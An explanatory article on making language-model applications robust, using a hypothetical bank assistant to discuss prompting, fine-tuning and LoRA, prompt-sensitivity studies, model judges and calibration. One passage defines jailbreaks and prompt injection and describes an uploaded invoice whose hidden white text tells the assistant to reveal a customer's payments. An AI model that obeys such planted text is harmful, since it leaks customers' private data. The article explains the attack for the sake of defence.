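# Robustness of language-model applications: zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts, fine-tuning and safeguards

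## What makes a language-model application robust?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a summary or a line of code. Companies usually build an application on the model before offering it to customers. They write standing instructions for the model, connect it to company data, sometimes train it further, and add safeguards against misuse. The application is robust if it keeps doing what its developer intended when the input differs from what the developer expected. Real customers misspell words, phrase the same question in dozens of ways, ask for services the application does not offer, and occasionally try to use it for harmful purposes.

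An application that is highly accurate on clean test questions may still fail when conditions vary. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) define robustness as a model's ability to maintain "consistent performance, reliability, and adherence to intended behaviour" when inputs, contexts or the underlying data vary. They also point out that researchers share no standard definition, so two studies of "robustness" may have measured different things.

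### One request, from customer to answer

A hypothetical bank has a support assistant that receives 100,000 requests a day through a chat window. The assistant answers questions about accounts, cards, transfers and fees. It can look up a balance, freeze a card, and read letters or invoices that customers upload. It does not give tax or investment advice.

A customer types: "the machine at the airport kept my card, what now". The application does not send the model those words alone. It places them after a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer puts before every user's request. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, gives the usual order of such a prompt: the assistant's identity, then its instructions, then examples if there are any, then context. For the bank, the context might be the customer's list of cards and the help page on lost ones. (OpenAI now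 calls this text the "developer" message; as OpenAI (2024) noted, the older name was "system".)

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are chunks of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI's models give the developer's message priority over the user's, and the guide likens the developer's message to a function in a computer program and the user's message to the values passed to it. The comparison is imperfect because a value cannot rewrite a function, but a customer's message can contain instructions that the model also processes. The model generates its answer token by token, with some randomness in the choice, so the same request can produce different answers.

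Safeguards can be applied at several points along this path. The model's maker may have trained it to refuse certain requests. The bank can write prohibitions into the system prompt. It can also run a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as allowed or forbidden, on the customer's message before it reaches the main model, on the draft answer before it reaches the customer, or on both. If the assistant can take actions such as freezing a card, ordinary program code can require proof of identity first, regardless of what the model has written.

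### Changing the text or changing the weights

The developer can change the model's input text and its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output. The common vocabulary for these approaches comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3.

A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the request, with no worked examples. The bank might write, "Sort this message into one of the following twelve categories." A few-shot prompt adds a few example inputs with the desired outputs, such as four customer messages, each with its correct category. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, because that was how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. The examples don't change the model's weights, so any effect they have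 lasts for only one request, and the application has to send them again with the next.

Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues. The model learns the bank's categories, so the prompt no longer needs to spell them out.

"Fine-tuned prompting" means sending prompts to a fine-tuned model, though people sometimes speak of it as a separate technique. A bank that fine-tunes a model still gives it a system prompt and can still put examples in that prompt.

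OpenAI recommends that developers try a zero-shot prompt first, then a few-shot prompt, and fine-tuning only if neither works. Anthropic prefers prompts to fine-tuning because people can read them, which helps in tracing faults, and because they preserve the model's general knowledge, some of which fine-tuning can erase. In 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote that zero-shot prompts have a "potential for robustness". They also warned that a fine-tuned model may rely on accidental features of its training examples and do badly on inputs unlike those examples, but they did not fine-tune GPT-3 to test this.

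OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, the company closed the service to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. A bank starting today would have to use another supplier or a model whose weights it can download.

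### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheap

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, which produces a second complete copy of a very large model. Most developers who want to avoid this use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in *LoRA* (2021).

A model keeps most of its weights in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that multiply the data passing through. Call one of these grids *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it, so that the model computes with

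*W* + *BA*

and training adjusts only *B* and *A*. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size. It then holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is again a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so the addition works, but the two together hold only 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. That is 0.8% of the original.

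This saving limits the changes LoRA can make, because every column of *BA* is a combination of the same 16 columns of *B*. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs no more than this, and on GPT-3 they got good results with ranks as low as one or two. Training begins with *B* at zero, so *BA* is also zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the developer can permanently add *BA* to *W*, and the adapted model runs no slower than the original. Alternatively, the developer can store the small matrices separately and swap them. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 stored this way take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

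*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on open models. It tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when the data exceeded what its small matrices could hold, and when the experimenters applied it only to the model's attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done.

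Other results are less favorable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison on Llama-2-7B, an older open model, in which LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning on instruction data, and only rank 256 closed the gap. LoRA was also more sensitive to the learning rate in that comparison, which may partly explain why results disagree. For a bank with a few thousand short customer messages, LoRA will probably perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning, provided that the bank chooses the learning rate carefully and adapts all the layers.

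### Four parts of robustness

In Kumar and Mishra's general description, a model is robust to the degree that its output stays stable or correct when something disturbs the input, or when the input comes from a different source than the training data. They distinguish seven overlapping dimensions, including fairness and logical reasoning. Four parts of robustness matter most for an application like the bank's.

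One part of robustness is giving stable answers when a prompt is reworded. "How do I block my card?" and "I need my card stopped" should lead to the same procedure. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning, whether the customer or the developer wrote it. Instability can affect only part of an answer. In a reply about overdrafts, for example, a rewording could change only the sentence that states the fee. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) criticizes the usual methods for treating an answer as a single whole.

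A robust application tolerates noisy input, such as typos, missing words, bad grammar and speech-to-text errors. It also recognises out-of-scope requests, which are those it was not built to handle. If a customer asks the bank's assistant how to declare rental income, the assistant should reply that it cannot help with tax.

The last part of robustness is resistance to deliberate misuse, and two kinds of attack are very common. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model has been trained or instructed to refuse, such as writing a convincing text message to trick other customers out of their passwords. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that the application reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. For example, an invoice uploaded to the bank's assistant might contain, in tiny white letters, an instruction to reveal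 the customer's recent payments.

These parts require different behavior from the assistant. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses robustness as the sum of three terms, computed for the worst disturbance within a permitted range: the error on the original input, the error on the disturbed input, and the distance between the two outputs. A typo or a paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the bank wants that distance to be small. But the assistant should decline a tax question or a jailbreak, so it fails if it responds as usual.

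A system can do well on one part of robustness and badly on another. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected 22,500 requests from banking and other fields, covering 150 purposes such as moving money between accounts. They also collected 1,200 out-of-scope requests, which fitted none of those purposes. They fine-tuned BERT, a small early language model, to name the purpose of each request. It labelled 96.9% of the in-scope requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones, giving the rest one of the 150 labels. Increasing the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250 raised the share it recognised to 59.2%.

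Those percentages are out of date, but the problem remains, because a test made up only of questions that the bank expects will never expose the failure. It is also hard to define what falls outside an application's scope. When Larson and colleagues asked people to write out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the results were actually out of scope.

Typos and other noise also affect models differently from rewording. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lower the accuracy of even the largest models it covers by several points, while paraphrases written by a language model did little harm. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a one-character typo in 5% of the words lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, from 82.10% to 74.85%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons before it answers, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, even though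 its written reasoning usually showed that it had noticed the typo. Both are small models that newer ones have overtaken, and exam questions are not bank requests. Still, if accuracy on the bank's requests fell as much as GPT-5-thinking-nano's did, the bank would see about 4,800 more wrong answers a day.

If an application handles accidental errors well, that is weak evidence that it will resist attacks. Typos are random, so an assistant that mishandles one odd phrasing in ten thousand will rarely receive it by accident. An attacker searches for that phrasing and, once they find it, can use it every time.

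Improving one part of robustness can also worsen another. If the bank tells its assistant to decline whenever it is unsure what the customer wants, the assistant will correctly decline more tax questions but also wrongly decline more garbled messages about stolen cards.

### The two errors of a safeguard

Any safeguard can fail by letting harm through or by blocking a harmless request. Researchers usually report the first failure as harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfills. They report the second as the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

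The rate of harmful compliance depends on which parts of the application the testers switched on. It differs from a filter's miss rate because the main model may still refuse a harmful request that the guard model misses.

Even with a low false positive rate, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of the bank's 100,000 daily requests are harmful, and a filter catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 1%. The filter misses ten harmful requests and blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. If the bank makes the filter less strict, it will block fewer harmless requests but miss more harmful ones.

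Which error is worse depends on the request. Larson and colleagues judged it worse to miss an out-of-scope request than to turn away a legitimate one, because a user who gets a fallback message can try again. That reasoning holds for a question about opening hours, but less well for the customer at the airport, whose card is in the machine and whose second attempt may be blocked by the same filter.

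## How much does the wording of a prompt matter?

Researchers disagree about how serious prompt sensitivity is. They differ over how to score a model's answers and whether to look at its average accuracy or its performance on individual requests.

### Large gaps in older models

In the best-known result, Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the characters between fields, and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, reviews this and later work. In one comparison from that review, Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, scored only 9.4% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best. This 70-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than the 7-billion-parameter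 version, but its scores varied slightly more from prompt to prompt.

These gaps are spreads, meaning the accuracy under the best prompt minus the accuracy under the worst. A spread depends on only two prompts, and it can't shrink as the tester tries more. The standard deviation across templates (the fixed texts into which the tester inserts each question) is less sensitive to one unusual result because it uses the accuracy under every template. Neither measure tracks whether the answer to a particular question changes between prompts.

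### Was the scoring at fault?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers scored answers. Many earlier studies used log-likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model never writes an answer. A template that makes "(1)" a more likely continuation than "A" can shift those probabilities even if the model would have answered correctly in its own words. For open-ended questions, testers often compared words or searched the answer for a fixed pattern, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong.

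Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The researchers used 12 templates with different instruction wording, option labels and ways of requesting a response. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods where possible. They also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each response matched the correct answer, giving it the question, the correct answer and the response.

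The two methods gave very different results for the same models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005, or half a percentage point. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge, where 1 would mean that every template ranked the models identically.

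The benefit didn't depend on using a language model as the judge. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scoring already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also supports the diagnosis. It scored each multiple-choice option by its most probable paraphrase instead of its original wording, which narrowed the gap between models' scores in English and Spanish, including for open models with up to 120 billion parameters.

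However, rigid scoring was only part of the explanation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation between rankings of the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

An artifact in a benchmark can be a real fault in an application. Suppose the bank's software forwards a message only if the model writes exactly "lost card". If a reworded prompt makes the model write "The category is: lost card", a person would accept the answer, but the software would not forward the message. The bank can fix this by loosening the software's matching rule, without changing the model.

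### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check their judge, Hua and colleagues also had people label answers. For each benchmark, people labeled one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, the 12 answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 73% of questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
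| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues took these labels as further evidence that templates have little effect. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by only half a point across templates, but its answers to 14% of the labelled questions changed between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA-Diamond, its answers to nearly half of the labelled questions did. The models always chose the most probable next token, so randomness probably explains little of this change.

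The 73% figure makes the problem look worse than it would be for a single rewording, since one odd answer in twelve is enough to count against a question. Per-item disagreement between two templates is a better guide. It is the share of questions that the model gets right under one template and wrong under the other. Hua and colleagues did not report it directly, but it follows from the agreement statistic that they did report, Fleiss' kappa. If *D* is the average disagreement between two templates and *p* is the share of all answers that are correct, then

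κ = 1 − *D* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

The combined kappa was 0.81. Since 2*p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.5, *D* was at most 0.19 × 0.5, or 9.5%. For Gemma-2 on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, where kappa was 0.77 and roughly 90% of answers were correct, *D* was about 4%. If the same rate applied to the bank's requests, about 4,000 of them a day would be answered correctly with one of two equivalent prompts and incorrectly with the other.

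An average can stay still while this happens because gains and losses cancel. Suppose the bank tests two system prompts, A and B, on a day's 100,000 requests, and each gives 90,000 correct answers. In the most extreme case, their errors do not overlap at all:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| **A wrong** | 10,000 | 0 |

The spread and the standard deviation are both zero, yet the two prompts differ in correctness on 20,000 requests, or 20%. If the bank switched from A to B, its reported accuracy would not change, but 10,000 customers whom A would have answered correctly would get a wrong answer. At the other extreme, A and B fail on the same 10,000 requests and never differ in correctness. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of requests. The bank cannot tell which case it is in from the accuracy figures alone.

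Sadrieh measured how much of this variation an average hides. For each example, the thesis subtracts the score under that example's worst template from the score under its best, and averages the result over all examples. This is the local span. The global span comes from averaging first: it is the gap between the best and worst template over the whole dataset. The global span can never be larger than the local one, and the share that averaging hides is

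1 − global span / local span

In the bank's extreme case, the local span is 20%, the global span is zero, and the hidden share is 100%. If B instead failed on every request that A failed on, plus some others, the hidden share would be zero, because A would do at least as well as B on every request.

Across 11 test datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an average of 54% of the gap between an example's best and worst templates came from how those templates interacted with that example, rather than from some templates being better overall. This hidden share exceeded 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task on which a few templates did badly throughout.

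The thesis scored answers by how much of their wording matched a reference, so Hua and colleagues' objection to rigid scoring could apply here too. Rigid scoring probably doesn't account for much, though, because most of the tasks have short, fixed answers and the output samples Sadrieh read were in the right format. The hidden share was also smaller in the larger model of each family, falling from 57% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 41% for Qwen.

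If the best wording differs from one request to the next, the bank cannot solve the problem by finding a single best prompt. A prompt that works well may also stop working well if the bank changes models. When Sadrieh picked the best single template for each dataset, it was the same for two small models on only about 30% of datasets.

### Why equivalent prompts diverge

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts. When the two are close together, the difference they make to the log probability of the correct next token is at most about

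‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how strongly that log probability responds to small changes in the hidden state, and the other factor is the distance between the two states. If a model brought the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together as it processed them, the limit would fall. An image classifier that Liu and Chu examined did something similar with pictures of the same kind of object. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the distance grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers, and the limit rose too.

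The outputs may differ little even when the limit is high. The approximation is also less reliable when the hidden states are far apart. Liu and Chu's stronger evidence is that the model became less sensitive to wording when they forced the two states to coincide at a chosen layer. They tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most commercial assistants.

### Newer models

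*Brittlebench* includes two leading commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the latter run with minimal reasoning. On average over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos and spacing errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. The testers asked each model to write the letter of its answer, so log-likelihood scoring cannot explain these losses.

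The benchmark also divides the variation in correctness into differences between questions, because some are harder than others, and differences within a question, when a model answers one version correctly and another incorrectly. For some models, variation within questions made up as much as half of the total. This is an upper estimate of the effect of wording, since each version ran only once and some answers would have changed on a second run even with the same wording.

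*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found more stability in a different kind of task, in which models chose what to rescue first, for example a dog or a watercolor painting left out in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded the prompts, and two model judges rejected any rewrite that changed the situation. On the 262 prompts that remained, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living being first. This result is also an average, so individual choices may still have changed in both directions.

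Together, these results suggest that ordinary paraphrasing now changes a good model's average accuracy by a few points at most, and often by less than one. They are much weaker evidence that any single answer will stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

### Are model judges sensitive to wording too?

Hua and colleagues' argument depends on the judge giving consistent verdicts. To check this, they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini and got almost identical accuracies. This check did not test whether rewording the judge's instructions changes its verdicts, but several studies from 2026 have.

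*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest study. It tested 25 judges on 880 items, including Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen models but none from OpenAI. Each item came with two wordings of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" A judge may answer the same prompt differently each time, so each wording was run twice. The study's measure is the agreement between a judge's answers across the two wordings minus the agreement between its answers to identical prompts.

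When Claude Haiku, for example, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time if the instructions stayed the same and 79.2% of the time if they changed, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. Across all the judges that were consistent enough under unchanged instructions, the average loss was 18.1 points for rating coherence, 5.7 for judging whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After the researchers accounted for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only the losses on coherence and truth clearly exceeded the 2 points they considered meaningful.

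Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, on which a judge can easily change a 3 to a 4. The loss fell to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low". Newer judges were not always better. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points on coherence, but Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

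*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows that a language model judging answers can change its verdicts even when its prompt stays the same. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts, at the setting that should make its output least random. When the same comparison was run again, the overall score moved by about one point, but the result changed between a win, a loss and a tie on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 results moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average.

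Changing the judge's instructions added to this instability. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the overall score hardly moved, but the share of results that changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in reruns with the same prompt. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and also dropped some other instructions, the share was 28.2 points higher than in those reruns, mostly because the judge declared more ties. Both edits were larger than a paraphrase because they altered what the judge had to do.

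The share of verdicts that stay the same after a prompt is reworded is hard to interpret unless the original prompt is also repeated. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the judge Qwen3.5-397B kept 92% of its verdicts when its instructions and output format changed, but some of the other 8% might have changed even with the same prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reduced this problem by asking 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts and comparing the majority verdicts. These differed in 5 of 20 cases, though the test covered only ten questions and two judges.

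Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They wrote five versions of each judge's instructions and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa. Repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five versions, kappa averaged 0.40 in their results table, but they report a drop to 0.24 in the text. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

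One of their tasks, comparing an answer with a known correct one, closely resembles what Hua and colleagues asked of their judge. On that task, kappa ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen model to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. Hua and colleagues gave their judge an easier version of the task, because it only had to decide whether an answer matched, not grade it from 1 to 5. Their judge also agreed closely with human labels. So their finding that average accuracy is fairly stable holds up, but other model judges or other instructions might not be as reliable.

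### Several phrasings and a vote

An application can send the same request under several wordings and take the most common answer. Suppose that three wordings are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

If all three wordings fail on the same requests, a majority vote is still right only 90% of the time. Real wordings fall between this case and fully independent failures, because they share a model and so share some of its mistakes. Sadrieh found that different templates fail on different examples, which is a reason to expect some benefit from voting.

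Subasic and colleagues tested the idea on judges, using three datasets with human scores. With only the default instructions, the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49. Averaging over five wordings raised these correlations to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. Accepting a score only when more than half of the wordings agreed on it raised them further, to 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55.

That last method leaves some cases undecided. On tasks with more than two possible scores, only 59% of cases reached such a majority, and some of the improvement may come from leaving out the difficult ones. When the researchers used averages for the undecided cases, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, lower than with plain averaging on two of the three datasets. They did not test whether asking five times with the same wording would have worked as well.

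For the bank, a vote across wordings makes sense when the answer is a category or a decision, such as whether a message reports a stolen card. If the wordings produce different answers, the assistant can ask the customer a question or pass the case to an employee. Votes are harder to count when every answer is a differently worded paragraph. Each extra wording also requires another call to the model. Subasic and colleagues cut the average from five calls to about two by training a small classifier to predict which cases needed more than one.

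### Correcting typing errors first

The application can also clean up a customer's message before answering it. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage method for this in *Robustness of Prompting*. They first damaged sample questions with changes such as scrambled letters and swapped words, then paired each with its original. A language model used these pairs to write an instruction for repairing new questions. A model then wrote further instructions for solving the repaired questions.

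On six sets of arithmetic problems, average accuracy was 84.3% with clean text and 77.5% after letters were scrambled or changed. The full method raised it to 82.2%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Some of that gain came from the added guidance on solving the problem, since prompting the model with step-by-step reasoning, without the correction stage, raised accuracy to 80.2%.

Mu and colleagues tested older models on the same kinds of errors they had used to write the repair instruction. Their arithmetic problems also had an original text to restore. A bank's customer might type an unusual surname or an account reference that looks like a mistake, and a program that changes it could send a payment to the wrong person. The bank would be safer using the cleaned-up text to work out what the customer wants, but taking names, amounts and account numbers from the original message.

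### Training on many phrasings

Voting and correction leave the model unchanged, so the application has to apply them to every request. A developer who fine-tunes a model can instead include several phrasings of each training example. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on 48 training datasets, then tested the resulting models on 11 datasets with tasks they had not seen.

Shuffling all the phrasings together, the simplest approach, gave higher accuracy than two more structured arrangements on three of the four models. Models trained on several phrasings generally beat those trained on one, though adding phrasings helped less as their number grew. Shuffling did not reliably make the answers to individual examples more consistent.

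Sadrieh traced part of the problem to conflicts during training. A gradient determines whether training raises or lowers each weight, and by how much. In Llama-3.2-1B, different phrasings of the same examples produced gradients that would move 57% of the weights in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these gradients, and the conflicts cancelled about a fifth of their strength.

The thesis proposes gradient merging to deal with this. One version, Prompt-TIES, calculates a separate gradient for each phrasing and sets the smallest 20% of its entries to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries across phrasings and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Suppose four phrasings give entries of +0.6, +0.5, −0.2 and −0.1 for one weight, all large enough to survive the trimming. An ordinary average gives +0.2, while Prompt-TIES drops the two negative values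 and gives +0.55. A variant, Prompt-DARE, instead removes 20% of the entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

On the two small models, which Sadrieh fully fine-tuned, gradient merging roughly halved the variation in scores across phrasings of the same example. The measure excluded examples that a model failed under every phrasing, because a model that is always wrong would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Gradient merging reduced accuracy somewhat on Llama-3.2-1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B. It did little to improve scores on the worst templates, and the models sometimes became more consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time.

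The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. According to the thesis, this is probably because LoRA's small matrices do not give the phrasings a common set of coordinates in which to compare their gradients one number at a time. The LoRA models were also the larger ones, so the experiment cannot show whether LoRA or model size was responsible. Two older methods, which add a penalty when a model treats equivalent phrasings differently, did well on some models but not on all four. A bank that fine-tunes with LoRA can still expect better average accuracy from shuffling varied phrasings into its training data, but it has little reason to expect that two customers who ask the same question differently will get the same answer.

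## When do examples in the prompt help, and when do they hurt?

Examples add information to a prompt, and whether they help depends mostly on what the model could already do without them. They usually make a model better at sorting messages into categories, and small models tend to gain the most. On mathematics problems, examples now barely help capable models and make some of them worse.

### What a model can pick up from examples

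A language model continues a text in whatever way its training has made probable. If the prompt contains four customer messages, each followed by a category name, the most probable continuation after a fifth message is another category name. The examples affect the answer through the model's attention layers, which bring information from earlier in the text into the calculation of each new token.

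Suppose the bank wants its assistant to label every message before answering it, and one example pairs "the machine kept my card" with the label CARD_RETAINED. The model can learn from this example that it should label the message instead of replying to it, that CARD_RETAINED is a permitted label, and that it should output only the label. The example also settles whether a card stuck in a machine counts as lost, which the bank's instructions may have left open. In a prompt for full replies, examples would also convey tone and length.

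Examples in a prompt often only tell the model which of its existing skills to use. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, cite a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that examples in classification tasks mainly show what typical inputs and outputs look like. But a model can also learn new connections between inputs and labels from examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, used Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, and replaced the category names with codes such as "class_00". Under the best conditions, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B still labelled about 80% of the questions correctly. Because the codes have no meaning of their own, the model must have learned from the examples what each one stood for.

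### Biases, and an early correction for them

Examples can also push a model towards particular answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) identified three biases in few-shot prompts. A model favours labels that occur often among the examples (majority label bias) and labels that occur near the end of the prompt (recency bias). It also favours words that were common in its training data, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia" (common token bias). If three of the bank's four examples, including the last, are questions about fees, the model becomes more likely to label a vague message as a fee question.

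The order of the examples matters because of recency bias. Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that reordering the same examples could greatly change accuracy, and that the best order for one model often did not suit another, as Su and colleagues note.

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues proposed, contextual calibration, measures the bias and then divides it out. The developer keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the customer's message with a text that carries no information, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give every label the same probability, so any difference is an estimate of the bias. For a real message, the developer then calculates

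score of a label = *p*(label | message) / *p*(label | "N/A")

and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose the model gives "fee question" a probability of 70% and "lost card" 30% when the message is "N/A". For a real message it gives them 60% and 40%. Without calibration, the answer is "fee question". With calibration, the scores are 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 and 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33, so the answer changes to "lost card".

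The method needs no extra training data, but it depends on "N/A" giving a good estimate of the bias. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a successor that instead uses random words from the task's own texts. Both versions had trouble with multi-sentence classification when the estimate was inaccurate, which led to another method, Batch Calibration. Contextual calibration also requires the probability of every label, which an application doesn't have if it receives only the finished text. The bank can reduce the first two biases more simply by giving each label the same number of examples and mixing up their order.

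### Worked solutions in mathematics

For mathematics problems, each example usually contains a worked solution as well as the answer. Researchers call this few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. It became popular because earlier models often answered without working through the problem. A simpler alternative leaves out the examples and adds the sentence "Let's think step by step."

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models still benefit from worked examples. The researchers gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 1,300 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The few-shot prompts contained 1 to 16 randomly chosen examples, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind of prompt.

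| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Examples the model wrote itself | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Examples the model wrote itself, with "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral, which its maker tuned for mathematical reasoning, lost almost ten points when the prompt contained examples from the dataset. Llama, a general-purpose model, gained 13. However, Llama did slightly better still with no examples and the one added sentence, so what it had lacked was a prompt to write out its working. (In their text, Pushkin and colleagues give 83.4% as Qwen's best score with dataset examples, but their results table has 87.6%.)

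Their explanation is that examples guide a model but also distract it, because it has to match an unfamiliar style and format while solving the problem. The Mathstral results support this, since nearly all of the loss disappeared when the examples were correct solutions that Mathstral had written itself. All three models are small and date from 2024, so we can infer little about today's leading models from the exact figures.

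### Better reasoning or a better format?

The same experiment shows how easily a tester can mistake a change in format for a change in reasoning. Pushkin and colleagues extracted the final answers from the same solutions in two ways. First, they used a rule that searched for the dataset's answer format, four hash signs followed by a number. Second, they used another prompt to get only the final number from the model.

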